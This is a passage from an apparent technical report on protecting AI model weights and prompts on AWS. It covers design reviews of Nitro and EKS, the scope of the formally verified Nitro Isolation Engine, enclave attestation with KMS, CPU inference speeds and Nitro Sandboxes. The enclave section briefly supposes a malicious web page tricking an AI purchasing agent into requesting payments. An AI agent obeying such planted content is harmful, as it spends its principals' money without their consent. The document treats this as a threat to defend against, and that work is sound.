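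NCC Group has since reviewed a different AWS product, EKS, in *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review* (Natesan and Leadbeater, 2025). Kubernetes is widely used software that decides which applications run on which servers, and EKS runs its central management part, the Kubernetes control plane, for customers. The review has some relevance here because many companies that serve AI models on groups of GPU instances use Kubernetes to manage them.

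AWS made eight claims about EKS, similar to those it made about Nitro: AWS staff have no interactive access to the control plane, cannot read customer content there, and can deploy software only through a controlled pipeline. The review lasted six weeks and again consisted mostly of interviews and documents. Natesan and Leadbeater confirmed all eight, and AWS announced the result as "independent affirmation" of its zero-operator-access approach.

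The NCC Group consultants did no hands-on testing and could not confirm "whether the implementation matches the design". They did not examine the automated accounts that can reach EKS systems, or which people hold the credentials for those accounts. One claim they confirmed is that internal administrative APIs cannot access content on the servers where customers' applications run. That finding depends on a list of permitted commands, but they did not review the code containing the list, which was out of scope.

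The EKS review adds almost no evidence about Nitro. Natesan and Leadbeater state that Nitro protects data held temporarily in memory, and they rely on that claim without testing it. Their report indicates that AWS and NCC Group were still using the same kind of design review two years later.

AWS also undergoes regular audits of its internal controls. AWS's *Fall 2025 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* announced reports on 185 services for the twelve months to September 2025. Covering controls over a whole year gives these reports one advantage over the NCC Group review. According to AWS's *SOC*, customers can download the SOC 2 report, which covers security, confidentiality and privacy, and anyone can read the SOC 3 report. A customer should check whether and how the auditors tested access to EC2 servers. An audit of who approves employees' permissions would be helpful, but it would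 not establish that the hypervisor contains no way to read memory.

Other researchers have examined parts of Nitro that NCC Group excluded. L1TF Reloaded tested the hypervisor on real servers, but from another tenant's position, and the formal proof covers isolation code on Graviton5 servers. Neither audits what AWS operators can do.

AWS has extended the operator-access claim to more products. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* makes the claim for the software that runs models in Amazon Bedrock, a service that lets customers use models without managing servers. The 2023 review covered the design of EC2's Nitro servers, so a Bedrock customer needs separate evidence for the software that AWS runs on those servers.

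### What a customer can infer about a newer GPU server

AWS introduced the P6-B200 instance, which uses NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, after the review. The seven claims apply to production Nitro servers in general, and AWS says all its modern instances use Nitro. If AWS manages P6-B200 servers with the same APIs and deployment pipeline as earlier Nitro servers, the consultants' reasoning about logins, tokens, logs and signed software should also apply to them. AWS seems unlikely to have built a separate management system with weaker rules for its most expensive machines. But this is an inference from what AWS says about its newer servers, and NCC Group has not confirmed it.

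It is less clear whether the claims cover GPUs, which Redford and Kuan never mention. Claim 2 covers customer content on the server. The GPU is part of the server, so the wording seems to include data in GPU memory. AWS's definition of customer content, which Natesan and Leadbeater reproduce, includes the data that customers send for processing and the results they get back, so weights, prompts and answers should count. The names and tags that customers give their resources do not count, so they should not contain confidential information.

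NCC Group judged claim 2 on the commands that AWS described in early 2023. A new kind of GPU server may need new commands, for instance to reset a GPU, collect its error records or update its firmware. Some of these could be risky if AWS designed them carelessly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that memory dumps and performance counters on an AI accelerator could let someone get around its protections. A command that collected a detailed crash report from a GPU might capture fragments of a prompt or the model weights. There is no public evidence that AWS has such a command, but no outside reviewer has publicly ruled it out for these servers.

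The company also can't learn from the review whether the hypervisor assigns the GPU to the right customer, whether anything wipes the GPU's memory before the next customer uses it, or whether NVIDIA's firmware is sound. The consultants did not examine the code and hardware involved, or assess the physical security that protects the unencrypted PCIe connection between the CPU and the GPU.

The company could reduce some of this uncertainty by asking AWS whether it has added or changed any administrative commands since April 2023, whether any of them act on the GPU, and what information they return. It could also ask whether an outside firm has reviewed them, and whether that firm examined the code or only the design. AWS might answer a large customer under a confidentiality agreement even if it won't publish the list. If AWS declines, the company would have to rely on AWS's own assurances about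 the newer commands and the favorable outside review of the older design.

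## What the Nitro Isolation Engine proof covers

NCC Group reviewed only Nitro's design, but AWS has mathematically proved that the code of the Nitro Isolation Engine on Graviton5 servers keeps virtual machines apart. The engine became available on June 10, 2026, with the launch of the M9g and M9gd instances (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS' powerful Graviton5 CPU makes its debut*). Both are general-purpose instances without GPUs, which currently limits the proof's usefulness for AI workloads.

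### Why AWS split the hypervisor

The Nitro Hypervisor does many jobs besides separating virtual machines. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, this complexity made the hypervisor much harder to prove correct, and AWS had not originally designed it for proof.

AWS therefore moved the isolation code into a new component written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. The design follows John Rushby's 1981 idea of a separation kernel, a minimal piece of software that enforces the boundaries between compartments and leaves all other decisions to other software. The rest of the hypervisor still decides which virtual machine runs next and how much memory it gets, but it no longer has the privileges to access a virtual machine's data. It has to send requests to the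 engine, which runs beneath it and checks each one.

For memory, the engine relies on a feature of the processor. A virtual machine uses its own memory addresses, and the processor converts them into real locations with the help of stage-two translation tables. A virtual machine cannot reach a location that is missing from its tables. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes control of these tables as the engine's main means of isolation. If the hypervisor wants to give a new customer a block of memory, the process is roughly this:

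1. The hypervisor sends the engine a request, known as a hypercall.
2. The engine checks the request. It should refuse if, for example, the block still belongs to another virtual machine.
3. The engine wipes any data that an earlier virtual machine left in the block.
4. It adds the block to the new virtual machine's tables.

The engine also controls access to registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, and to devices such as network cards and drives. Saidi writes that no other component mediates access to customer data.

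The engine helps protect against some insiders as well as other tenants. Someone who inserted malicious code into the main hypervisor would still have to get past the engine before reading a customer's memory. However, AWS could change the engine, which it also signs.

### How a proof differs from a test

A test runs a program on some inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. For example, a function that adds two 64-bit whole numbers, x and y, overflows if their sum exceeds 2^64 − 1, the largest value that fits in 64 bits. There are 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, or about 3 × 10^38, which is too many to test.

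Formal verification instead works out what has to be true before the addition for it to be safe. This is the weakest precondition:

x + y ≤ 2^64 − 1

Suppose the function's specification allows only inputs up to one million. The sum is then at most two million, so the addition is safe for every permitted input. Any code that calls the function must be proved to respect the limit.

AWS applied the same method to the engine. Each function has a contract with a precondition P, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition Q, which must hold afterward. For a piece of code c, the task is to prove

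P ⇒ wp(c, Q)

where wp(c, Q) is the weakest precondition under which c finishes and leaves the system in a state that satisfies Q.

Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual CPU that sends the engine a request to be turned on. The virtual CPU must already be on to send the request, so the contract requires the engine to return the error "AlreadyOn" and leave the rest of the system unchanged. An ordinary test would check the error code but might easily miss an unwanted change elsewhere in memory.

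AWS wrote the proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that helps people construct proofs and checks each step. University of Washington's *Isabelle/HOL* explains that proof assistants typically let only a limited part of their code create theorems. A mistake elsewhere, by a person or the automation, should then cause a proof to fail rather than produce a false theorem. AWS wrote the engine in μRust, a form of Rust without some of the language's more advanced features, to keep the proofs manageable.

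### The properties AWS proved

Functional correctness means that the engine does what its contracts specify. The contracts require each function to finish, so functional correctness rules out runtime errors that would stop the engine partway through. It also rules out memory-safety errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

But software can follow its specification perfectly and still leak secrets if the specification allows it. AWS therefore proved confidentiality separately, as a form of noninterference. Two states of the system, s and t, are indistinguishable to an observer if everything the observer can see is the same in both, which is written s ~ t. The engine must preserve this at every step:

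if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t)

Suppose two machines each have a public register containing 0 and a private register, which contains 0 in machine A and 1 in machine B. An observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. Both machines then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register contains 1. The program fails the noninterference test because the public registers now differ, which lets the observer work out the private value even though the program never copied it.

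For a company with a model in a virtual machine's memory, the theorem means that, apart from permitted disclosures, the observer would see the same results from the engine's proved operations even if the model's weights were different. Some disclosures are unavoidable. For example, a virtual machine can't have another virtual CPU turned on without revealing that request to the software that handles it.

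The strength of the result depends on which disclosures the theorem permits and who counts as an observer. A long list of permitted disclosures could make a correct proof nearly useless. In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues call their definition of the observer "expansive". Mulligan describes the engine as a boundary between the hypervisor and virtual machines, and between different customers' machines. Anyone relying on the proof for protection from AWS staff should check that the formal observer can see everything the main hypervisor can see.

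The proof also establishes integrity, meaning that operations on one virtual machine cannot alter another's private state. Another tenant therefore could not use the proved operations to tamper with a company's model.

The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and about 330,000 at the launch in June 2026. These figures indicate how much work AWS put in, but not how much of the engine it has verified. The closest comparison is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose proof, written in the same proof assistant, was about 250,000 lines when first announced. seL4's developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of its code, according to the University of Washington article. This is encouraging evidence that such proofs work in practice.

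Amazon Science claims that Nitro is the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud. This is easier to defend than Saidi's broader claim that it is "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", because researchers at Columbia Engineering (2021) had already made a similar claim for SeKVM, their verified version of the KVM hypervisor.

### Which operations the proof includes

Chong and colleagues list the coverage in their abstract:

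| Part of the engine | Status in the 2026 abstract |
|---|---|
| Core hypercalls for managing virtual machines | Proved |
| Power management, such as turning on a virtual CPU | Proved |
| Various utility hypercalls | Proved |
| Handling of aborts, when the processor cannot complete an instruction or memory access | Partly proved |
| PCI device management | Still to come |
| The virtual interrupt controller, which passes signals from devices to a virtual machine | Still to come |

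The abstract and Mulligan's announcement also make the broader claim that the system behaves as specified "for all operations". Given the list, this can only mean the operations that AWS has modeled and proved so far. Saidi limits the current result to the hypercalls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. AWS plans to extend the proof to every major part of the engine that affects security.

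The unproved parts still benefit from Rust and ordinary testing. AWS also uses property-based testing, which tries many generated inputs, and Kani, a tool that checks Rust code exhaustively within set limits. These methods give less assurance than a proof about every possible input.

The confidentiality proof treats each hypercall as a single indivisible step, but a Graviton5 processor has 192 cores, and that simplification might fail if two of them could change the same table at once. AWS used two other verification tools, Iris and Verus, to verify the locks and similar mechanisms that coordinate the cores. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) also describes Amazon's use of Verus on key components of the engine. A reviewer would need to see how these results connect to the main Isabelle proof.

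The proof does not cover whether the hypervisor will give a virtual machine enough processor time, because scheduling remains outside the engine. It also excludes the Nitro Cards and the EC2 control plane. The engine, and therefore the proof, is limited to Graviton5 servers. In his slides, Wilson describes the engine's white paper as covering the architecture that enforces isolation "across all AWS workloads", which is far too broad a description of the proof.

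### Assumptions about the compiler and hardware

AWS proved properties of the engine's Rust code, but the processor runs machine code that a compiler produces from it. The proof assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly, so a compiler bug could break the isolation even if everything proved about the Rust code is true. The seL4 developers have removed this assumption on some processors by also verifying the machine code.

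The AWS proof uses a formal description of the Graviton5 architecture and assumes that the real chip matches it. AWS reduces the risk of a mismatch by generating executable code from its specifications and using it for conformance tests. These tests can find errors in the description, but they cannot establish that the chip will always match it.

Saidi refers readers to AWS's white paper for more detail on the assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a useful guide to what else a customer should look for there. The seL4 developers assume that handwritten assembly code and the code that starts the kernel are correct, and that devices with direct access to memory are absent or behave properly. A customer can use this list to form questions about Nitro, but the items aren't necessarily weaknesses in it, because AWS may have handled any of them differently.

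The seL4 confidentiality proof does not cover secrets that leak through how long an operation takes, and neither Saidi nor Chong and colleagues claim that AWS's proof does. A processor can leak data this way while every instruction gives the correct result, as L1TF Reloaded demonstrated on older Intel servers. AWS tries to prevent such leaks through parts of the design that are separate from the proof. In *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, AWS explains that instances with fixed performance get dedicated resources, which is a sensible precaution. A c5.4xlarge instance, for example, gets eight processor cores.

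### GPU and Trainium servers

PCI device management is probably the most important gap in the proof for AI workloads, because GPUs normally attach to a server as PCI devices. A GPU can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the server's memory without going through the CPU's translation tables. Linaro, which develops software for Arm processors, explains that isolation therefore has to extend to devices. On Arm servers, the System Memory Management Unit (SMMU) checks devices' memory accesses.

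If the software that assigns devices mistakenly gave one customer's GPU access to another customer's memory, the first customer could read the second's data through the GPU, even if the CPU's tables were correct. A proof of PCI device management could rule out such mistakes, subject to its assumptions, but AWS has not yet announced one.

For now, the more basic problem is that most AI servers at AWS use other processors. AWS's *Accelerated computing Amazon EC2 instance types* lists Intel Xeon as the host processor for the P6-B200, and its *Specifications for Amazon EC2 accelerated computing instances* lists Intel for both Trn2 and Trn2u. CloudPrice's *p5e.48xlarge vs p6-b300.48xlarge*, a third-party comparison, lists AMD EPYC for the P5e and Intel Xeon for the P6-B300.

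The newest GPU servers arrived on December 1, 2026. Buck (2026), in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, announced two types, P7-VeraRubin and P7-Rubin. P7-VeraRubin uses NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, which pairs Rubin GPUs with NVIDIA's own Vera CPUs. Buck names the GPUs in P7-Rubin but not its host CPU.

Trainium3 is the closest to an exception. AWS advertises Graviton as Trainium's host CPU but doesn't specify a generation. The hardware site 3DTested reports that the first version of the Trn3 server uses Intel Xeon and the second uses Graviton. But AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) came out six months before the M9g and M9gd, which Amazon Science calls the first instance types with Graviton5. The Trn3 servers therefore probably launched with an older Graviton, although AWS could have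 changed it since.

| Instance | AI chip | Host CPU | Does it run the engine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5e | NVIDIA H200 | AMD EPYC | No |
| P6-B200 and P6-B300 | NVIDIA Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra | Intel Xeon | No |
| P7-VeraRubin | NVIDIA Rubin | NVIDIA Vera | No |
| P7-Rubin | NVIDIA Rubin | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Trn2 and Trn2u | AWS Trainium2 | Intel | No |
| Trn3, first version | AWS Trainium3 | Intel Xeon | No |
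| Trn3, second version | AWS Trainium3 | Graviton, generation unconfirmed | Probably not |

No current GPU or Trainium instance is thus publicly known to run the engine. A customer considering P7-Rubin or Trn3 should ask AWS exactly which CPU it uses and, if it is Graviton5, whether the proof now includes PCI device management. Even then, the proof would not cover the AI chip's own memory and firmware.

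The missing proof matters less to a company that rents a P6-B200 with all eight GPUs, because it probably has the whole server to itself while its model is running. A company on a smaller GPU instance may share the server with other tenants, so it has more to gain from proved isolation.

Customers can already benefit from the engine in other parts of an AI service. For example, a company could use an M9g instance to receive prompts, look up confidential documents and add them to the prompts, then send the combined prompts to a GPU server. The proven engine would help protect the prompts and documents while they were in the instance's memory, but not after they reached the GPU server.

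Haranas reported that AWS expects its next AI servers, which use Trainium4, to start entering production in the second half of 2027. The proof will become much more relevant to AI if AWS hosts these servers on Graviton5 or a later processor with the engine and finishes the proof for PCI devices.

### Whether outsiders can check the proof

InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS introduced the engine at its 2025 conference in a talk subtitled "Transparency through Mathematics". AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have publicly announced that it has done so.

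AWS has open-sourced AutoCorrode, the general library it built for proving μRust programs correct. Its tutorial at PLDI 2026, a programming languages conference, included hands-on exercises with examples from the engine. Researchers can use these to judge the method, but they would need the engine's complete code, specifications and proofs to check the result.

A computer should not need long to check the proof. An ordinary laptop checked an earlier version, about 250,000 lines long, in half an hour. Reviewers could then concentrate on whether the definitions and assumptions describe the protection customers need, and on which operations the proof omits. They would also need a way to confirm that AWS runs the code covered by the proof on its servers.

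## Running a model in a Nitro Enclave without a GPU

A company that licenses its model to a hospital and runs it in the hospital's AWS account may want to keep the weights from the hospital's administrators. The NCC Group review and the Isolation Engine proof don't cover this threat, only access by AWS staff and other tenants. A Nitro Enclave can keep the administrators out, but it has no GPU, so the model has to run on CPU cores, which severely limits which models are practical.

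### What an enclave has and lacks

An enclave gets its CPU cores and memory from the EC2 instance that launches it, called the parent instance. The parent can't use them again until the enclave stops. In AWS's example, an m5.4xlarge instance with 16 virtual CPUs (vCPUs) and 64 GiB of memory gives an enclave 2 vCPUs and 32 GiB, and keeps 14 vCPUs and 32 GiB. The hypervisor blocks everything on the parent, including its root user, from accessing the enclave's cores and memory. One parent can have up to four enclaves, at no extra charge.

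According to the AWS (2025) user guide, nobody can log in to an enclave. An enclave has no disk and keeps its files only in memory, so a model's weights have to be loaded and decrypted again after every restart. The hospital's administrators can't read the enclave's memory, but they can stop it at any time, so the enclave protects the model's secrecy but not its availability.

AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* lists several GPU and Trainium instances as supported parents, including the P5, P6-B300 and Trn2, but an enclave on one of these instances gets only CPU cores and memory. The accelerators stay with the parent. The list also includes the M9g, so an enclave can run on a Graviton5 server with the Nitro Isolation Engine. A customer relying on the proof should ask AWS whether it covers the boundary between an enclave and its parent.

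All traffic to and from an enclave goes through vsock, a local channel to the parent. A vsock address consists of a context ID, which works like an IP address, and a port number. For software in the enclave to reach an outside service, a proxy on the parent has to forward its messages. The enclave can encrypt the messages so that the parent can't read them, but the parent can still delay or drop them.

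Software inside the enclave also has to check where requests come from. AWS warns that on Amazon EKS, its managed Kubernetes service, every container on a server with the enclave plugin can communicate with that server's enclave. If the enclave answers every request, a compromised logging tool could use it as easily as the intended application.

None of this adds protection from AWS, because an enclave relies on the same hypervisor as an ordinary instance.

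### Releasing the key

The company still needs to get its weights into the enclave without showing them to the hospital. It can encrypt the weights and have AWS KMS release the key only to an enclave with the right measurements, which are stored in numbered platform configuration registers (PCRs).

The division of roles matters as much as the cryptography. In the user guide's terms, the company is the data owner and controls the KMS key, while the hospital runs the parent instance. The procedure, based on the guide, goes like this:

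1. **Encrypt the weights.** The company creates a KMS key in its own account and uses it to generate a data key. It encrypts the weights with the data key, then uploads them along with an encrypted copy of the data key. If it leaves a plaintext copy of the weights somewhere the hospital can reach, the remaining steps are pointless, and no error will reveal the mistake.

2. **Build the image.** A developer packages the model server as a Docker image, a standard format for distributing software. An AWS tool converts this into an enclave image file, which includes a Linux operating system and everything else the enclave needs to start. The hospital's administrators receive this file and can inspect it, so the company must not put unencrypted weights or passwords in it. This mistake doesn't cause an error either.

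3. **Record the measurements.** The build tool prints hashes of the image and its main parts. If the company later updates a library and forgets to approve the new hashes, KMS will refuse to release the key to the new enclave.

4. **Write the key policy.** The company adds a condition to the KMS key so that the hospital's instance can use it only for requests that carry approved measurements. The hospital's administrators must not be able to change this policy. If they can, or if another rule lets them use the key without the condition, the enclave will appear to work perfectly while they decrypt the weights elsewhere.

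5. **Launch the enclave.** An administrator reserves CPU cores and memory on the parent and starts the enclave. The launch fails if the enclave asks for more than the reserved amount. If someone starts it in debug mode, it runs, but its measurements consist entirely of zeros and a policy that expects real values will reject them. The command that lists running enclaves shows a "DEBUG_MODE" flag.

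6. **Request an attestation document.** Software in the enclave creates a pair of encryption keys and asks the hypervisor for a signed document containing its measurements and the public key. Only software inside the enclave can make this request, which stops an administrator on the parent from obtaining a document with a different public key. A company that uses its own key service instead of KMS has to check the signature, certificates and freshness itself. If it skips one of these checks, legitimate requests will still succeed, so it may not notice.

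7. **Receive the key.** The enclave sends the document and the encrypted data key to KMS through the parent. KMS checks the signature and compares the measurements with the policy. If they match, it encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key and sends it back the same way. The parent carries the reply but can't decrypt it. A mismatch produces an access error, whereas a missing or badly configured proxy produces a connection error.

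Mistakes that leave the enclave working are more dangerous than those that stop it, so the company should also test that decryption fails when it should. Before using real weights, it could try to decrypt the data key directly from the parent and then from an enclave in debug mode, and both attempts should fail.

### Which measurements to require

The company can choose among six measurements for its policy:

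| Measurement | What it identifies | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | The enclave image file | With any change to the software in the image |
| PCR1 | The Linux kernel and startup files | With a kernel or startup change |
| PCR2 | The application | With an application change |
| PCR3 | The parent's IAM role, which sets its permissions in AWS | When the parent uses another role |
| PCR4 | The parent's instance ID | With every new parent instance |
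| PCR8 | The certificate used to sign the image | With a new certificate |

AWS recommends combining PCR3 and PCR8 because the customer can then update the software without editing the key policy. This is convenient when one organization controls everything, but it's riskier for the company with the licensed model. PCR8 only identifies who signed the software, so anyone with the signing key could build an enclave that decrypts the weights and sends them to the parent, and KMS would approve it.

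The company should therefore either keep the signing key away from the hospital or require PCR0, which restricts the weights to one exact image. If it requires PCR0, it has to approve every update, which also gives it a chance to review what changed.

An expired signing certificate can also prevent an enclave from starting. The sample command in the user guide creates a certificate that lasts only 20 days. After that, launching an enclave signed with it fails with errors E36, E39 and E11. A service could run for weeks without a problem and then fail to start again after a routine restart.

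Even with a strict policy, the hospital can send any request to the model server. A bug in that server might let the hospital read the weights from memory with a carefully written request, and attestation would not detect it. The hospital can also train an imitation of the model on its answers. Limiting the number of requests would help prevent this, but an enclave doesn't do that by itself.

### How fast a CPU can generate text

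For a single user, the speed of a language model usually depends on how quickly the processor can read the weights from memory. An ordinary model uses nearly all of its weights to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. This gives a simple upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4 GB. With 200 GB/s of memory bandwidth, it can generate at most 50 tokens per second. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB and generates fewer than 6 tokens per second.

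A more realistic figure comes from the c7i.12xlarge, which has 48 vCPUs and 96 GiB of memory. Its Intel Xeon processor has eight memory channels, each of which moves 38.4 GB/s at the processor's maximum memory speed, for a total of about 307 GB/s. The instance has half of the processor's 96 vCPUs, so its proportional share is about 154 GB/s. It might get more when other tenants on the same processor are using little memory bandwidth.

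NVIDIA's H100, the GPU in AWS's P5 instances, has about 3,350 GB/s. The table gives the resulting upper limits for one stream of text.

| Hardware | Memory bandwidth | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| c7i.12xlarge, proportional share | 154 GB/s | 38 tokens per second | 4.4 tokens per second |
| One whole C7i processor | 307 GB/s | 77 tokens per second | 8.8 tokens per second |
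| One H100 GPU | 3,350 GB/s | 838 tokens per second | 96 tokens per second |

Real speeds will be lower on all of this hardware because no program uses the full memory bandwidth, and the processor must also read the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens in the conversation. For a model with the design of Meta's Llama 3 8B, this cache takes about 1 GB for 8,000 tokens at 16-bit precision. The processor then has to read 5 GB for each new token instead of 4 GB, which reduces the c7i.12xlarge's limit from 38 tokens per second to about 30.

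That is still faster than most people read. The 70-billion-parameter model generates at most 4.4 tokens per second, which would feel slow to someone waiting for an answer.

Long prompts are often a bigger problem. A processor can work on many prompt tokens at once, so the limit is usually arithmetic rather than memory. Each token requires roughly two operations per parameter, so a 2,000-token prompt takes about 32 trillion operations on an 8-billion-parameter model. A CPU that sustains 2 trillion operations per second would take 16 seconds to produce the first word. Software that uses the Xeon's matrix instructions well could be several times faster, but an H100 running at a third of its rated speed would finish in about a tenth of a second.

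Suppose the hospital wants 300-token summaries of 2,000-token patient records. On the c7i.12xlarge, the model would take about 16 seconds to read each record and 8 seconds to write the summary, so the enclave could produce about 3,600 summaries a day. This would be plenty for a small clinic that runs the job overnight, but too slow for a busy chatbot. GPUs also gain more than CPUs from serving many users at once, because they have enough arithmetic capacity to use each weight for dozens of conversations every time they read it.

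Mixture-of-experts models suit CPUs much better than their total size suggests, because they use only some of their weights for each token. At 4 bits, a model that has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time needs about 15 GB of memory but reads only about 1.5 GB per token. The c7i.12xlarge could generate up to about 100 tokens per second with such a model. A company that has to use an enclave should consider this kind of model before a dense one of similar quality.

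### A medical model in an enclave

In a healthcare example on its Compute Blog, AWS runs MedGemma 4B, Google's 4-billion-parameter medical model, in an enclave on a c7i.12xlarge instance. The model answers questions about text and medical images using llama.cpp, a program that can run language models on CPUs. Setup takes about 10 minutes.

The post doesn't report how fast the model runs. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 2 GB, so the instance's share of memory bandwidth would limit the model to 77 tokens per second. At 16 bits, the limit would be 19. The MedGemma family also includes a 27-billion-parameter version for harder tasks, which could generate at most about 11 tokens per second at 4 bits.

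The example shows how the parts fit together, but it doesn't demonstrate that the protections work. Its setup starts the enclave in debug mode so the user can watch the startup messages. According to AWS's user guide, attestation documents from such an enclave can't be used for cryptographic attestation, so either the demonstration's key policy accepts something weaker than real measurements, or KMS should refuse the request. Anyone who adapts the code should turn off debug mode and check that KMS refuses requests from outside the enclave.

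The scripts also download and encrypt the model on the parent instance, whose administrators could copy the weights before encryption. This is harmless with MedGemma, which anyone can download, but a company with a secret model would have to encrypt it in its own environment first. AWS says the example is for education only and that, in production, the model's owner and its user should have separate accounts.

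Prompts get less protection than weights in this design. The user types questions on the parent, the parent fetches images and passes them to the enclave, and the system saves both prompts and answers in a database outside the enclave. If the hospital wants to hide patient data from its own server administrators, it needs to encrypt each prompt on the doctor's computer and decrypt it only inside the enclave. It also needs to encrypt each answer inside the enclave and decrypt it only on the doctor's computer.

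Cape Privacy, a company quoted on AWS's product page for enclaves, has also used them with language models. The page doesn't give the models' size or speed. Most of the other customers it quotes use enclaves to protect cryptographic keys, passwords or payment data, which takes far less computing power.

### Using an enclave beside a GPU server

For larger models, it makes more sense to run the model on a GPU and give the enclave a small, sensitive part of the work, such as removing personal data from prompts. A hospital could send an encrypted patient note to an enclave, which would replace the patient's name and date of birth with codes. The GPU server would summarize the altered note, and the enclave would put the original details back before returning the summary to the doctor.

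A small model that recognizes names and dates can run quickly on a few CPU cores. But it will miss some of them, and an unusual diagnosis or job might identify the patient even if the model catches every name. The hospital should measure how often either happens in its own records before relying on the method.

Enclaves are also good for holding keys that an AI agent needs to use but shouldn't be able to read. Microsoft's *Shrinking the trusted computing base for sensitive cloud workloads*, which is about Azure, describes a signing service that shares a machine with logging and routing software that doesn't need the signing key. It notes that AI agent systems have the same problem when they handle credentials.

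An AI purchasing agent could send each payment to an enclave for signing. The enclave would check the amount and recipient against fixed rules and return a signature without revealing the key. An attacker who tricked the agent with a malicious web page might still get it to request a payment that the rules allow, but would not be able to steal the key and sign larger ones.

Decrypting model weights in an enclave and then passing them to the parent instance's GPU is less useful. The enclave would protect the long-term key, but the parent's administrators could copy the weights as soon as they arrived. A company that needs a GPU and must hide the weights from those administrators has to lock down and attest the whole instance.

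AWS has a ready-made application that keeps a web server's private key in an enclave. It prevents software on the parent from copying the key, but the web server runs on the parent and handles the decrypted traffic. Installing the application in front of a GPU model therefore does not by itself hide users' prompts from the parent.

The enclave and the GPU can be on the same EC2 instance if AWS supports that instance type as an enclave parent. AWS's documentation for its China regions lists the P6-B300 and P6e-GB200 as supported, but not the P6-B200 or Trn3. That list predates the P7 instances that Buck announced in December 2026. If the chosen GPU instance doesn't support enclaves, the customer can put the enclave on a cheaper instance nearby and link the two over an encrypted network connection.

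### Nitro Sandboxes

Enclaves take some effort to adopt because developers have to split an application into two parts that communicate through vsock. On November 9, 2026, AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes, which apply a similar idea to ordinary containers. A container is a packaged application that normally shares the operating system's kernel with other containers on the same server. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) explains in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* that each sandbox instead gets its own small virtual machine and kernel. It runs beside the parent instance, directly on the Nitro Hypervisor, and takes its resources from the parent.

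AWS particularly recommends sandboxes for AI agents that write and run their own code. If an agent runs malicious code that breaks into the kernel, the damage should stay inside the virtual machine where the code ran.

Cross (2026), in *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*, writes that customers on EKS can turn the feature on with one line of configuration and don't need to change their applications. They choose between two modes:

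- "isolated-sandbox" protects the server and its other containers from the code in the sandbox. The customer's server administrators remain trusted.
- "confidential-sandbox" also protects the sandbox from those administrators. It supports attestation, so AWS KMS can withhold a key until the sandbox presents the right measurements.

Confidential mode is therefore the one to compare with an enclave. A company could use this mode to run a small model, or a tool that removes personal data, without redesigning the application around vsock.

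Nitro Sandboxes have no GPU pass-through, according to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026). A language model inside one faces the same CPU limits as in an enclave. InfoQ also reports that each vCPU supports at most five sandboxes, and that only half the compute is available on instances with simultaneous multithreading (SMT), where two vCPUs share each physical core.

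On a c7i.12xlarge, the first of these limits allows 240 sandboxes, compared with four enclaves. If the sandboxes shared the instance's 96 GiB of memory equally, each would have 0.4 GiB, which could be enough for a simple agent that calls a model elsewhere but not for the 4 GB of weights in the earlier example. The SMT restriction matters more for running models, especially for processing long prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Customers can avoid this restriction by choosing Graviton, whose vCPUs are separate physical cores.

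Sandboxes also appear to be more open than enclaves. Cross warns that an agent can still make unauthorized network calls from inside a sandbox, so customers need network rules to limit where it can send data. Cross also says that standard Kubernetes commands still work, including "kubectl exec", which runs a command inside a container. This is convenient in isolated mode, but in confidential mode it could let an administrator open a shell and read the data the sandbox is supposed to hide.

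AWS may well block or restrict the command in confidential mode, since Cross doesn't distinguish between the two modes on this point. A customer can find out by running the command as a cluster administrator on a sandbox that holds only test data.

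## Running a model on an attested GPU or Trainium instance

EC2 customers have long been able to build a GPU server that their own administrators cannot log in to, by leaving every login tool out of its software, but they had no way to prove this to anyone else. A company that licensed its model to a hospital, for example, had to trust the hospital's claim that the server receiving the weights was built this way. On September 23, 2025, AWS (2025) introduced EC2 instance attestation, which provides this proof on many instances with GPUs or AI chips.

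AWS could have added GPUs to Nitro Enclaves instead. According to Kazuya's transcript of a 2025 talk, AWS product manager William Yap said that AI customers also wanted storage and faster networking, and that an enclave with all of these would start to look like an ordinary instance.

An attested instance is easier to use than an enclave because the application keeps its network connection, disks and GPU. It is also riskier, because it is a full Linux server on a network and a flaw in any of its services could expose the model, whereas an enclave communicates through one local channel.

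### How one value covers the whole image

The evidence comes from NitroTPM, which conforms to TPM 2.0, the industry standard for security modules, according to AWS's *NitroTPM for Amazon EC2 instances*. It has 24 PCRs, the registers that hold measurements. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which works like this:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(data))

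Here H is a cryptographic hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The result depends on everything measured into the register so far and the order in which it was measured. If altered software runs at startup, it can't remove its own entry from the startup registers without restarting the machine.

An Attestable AMI is a machine image built so that one register, PCR 4, covers all of its contents. An AWS engineer describes the chain in Kazuya's transcript of another 2025 talk:

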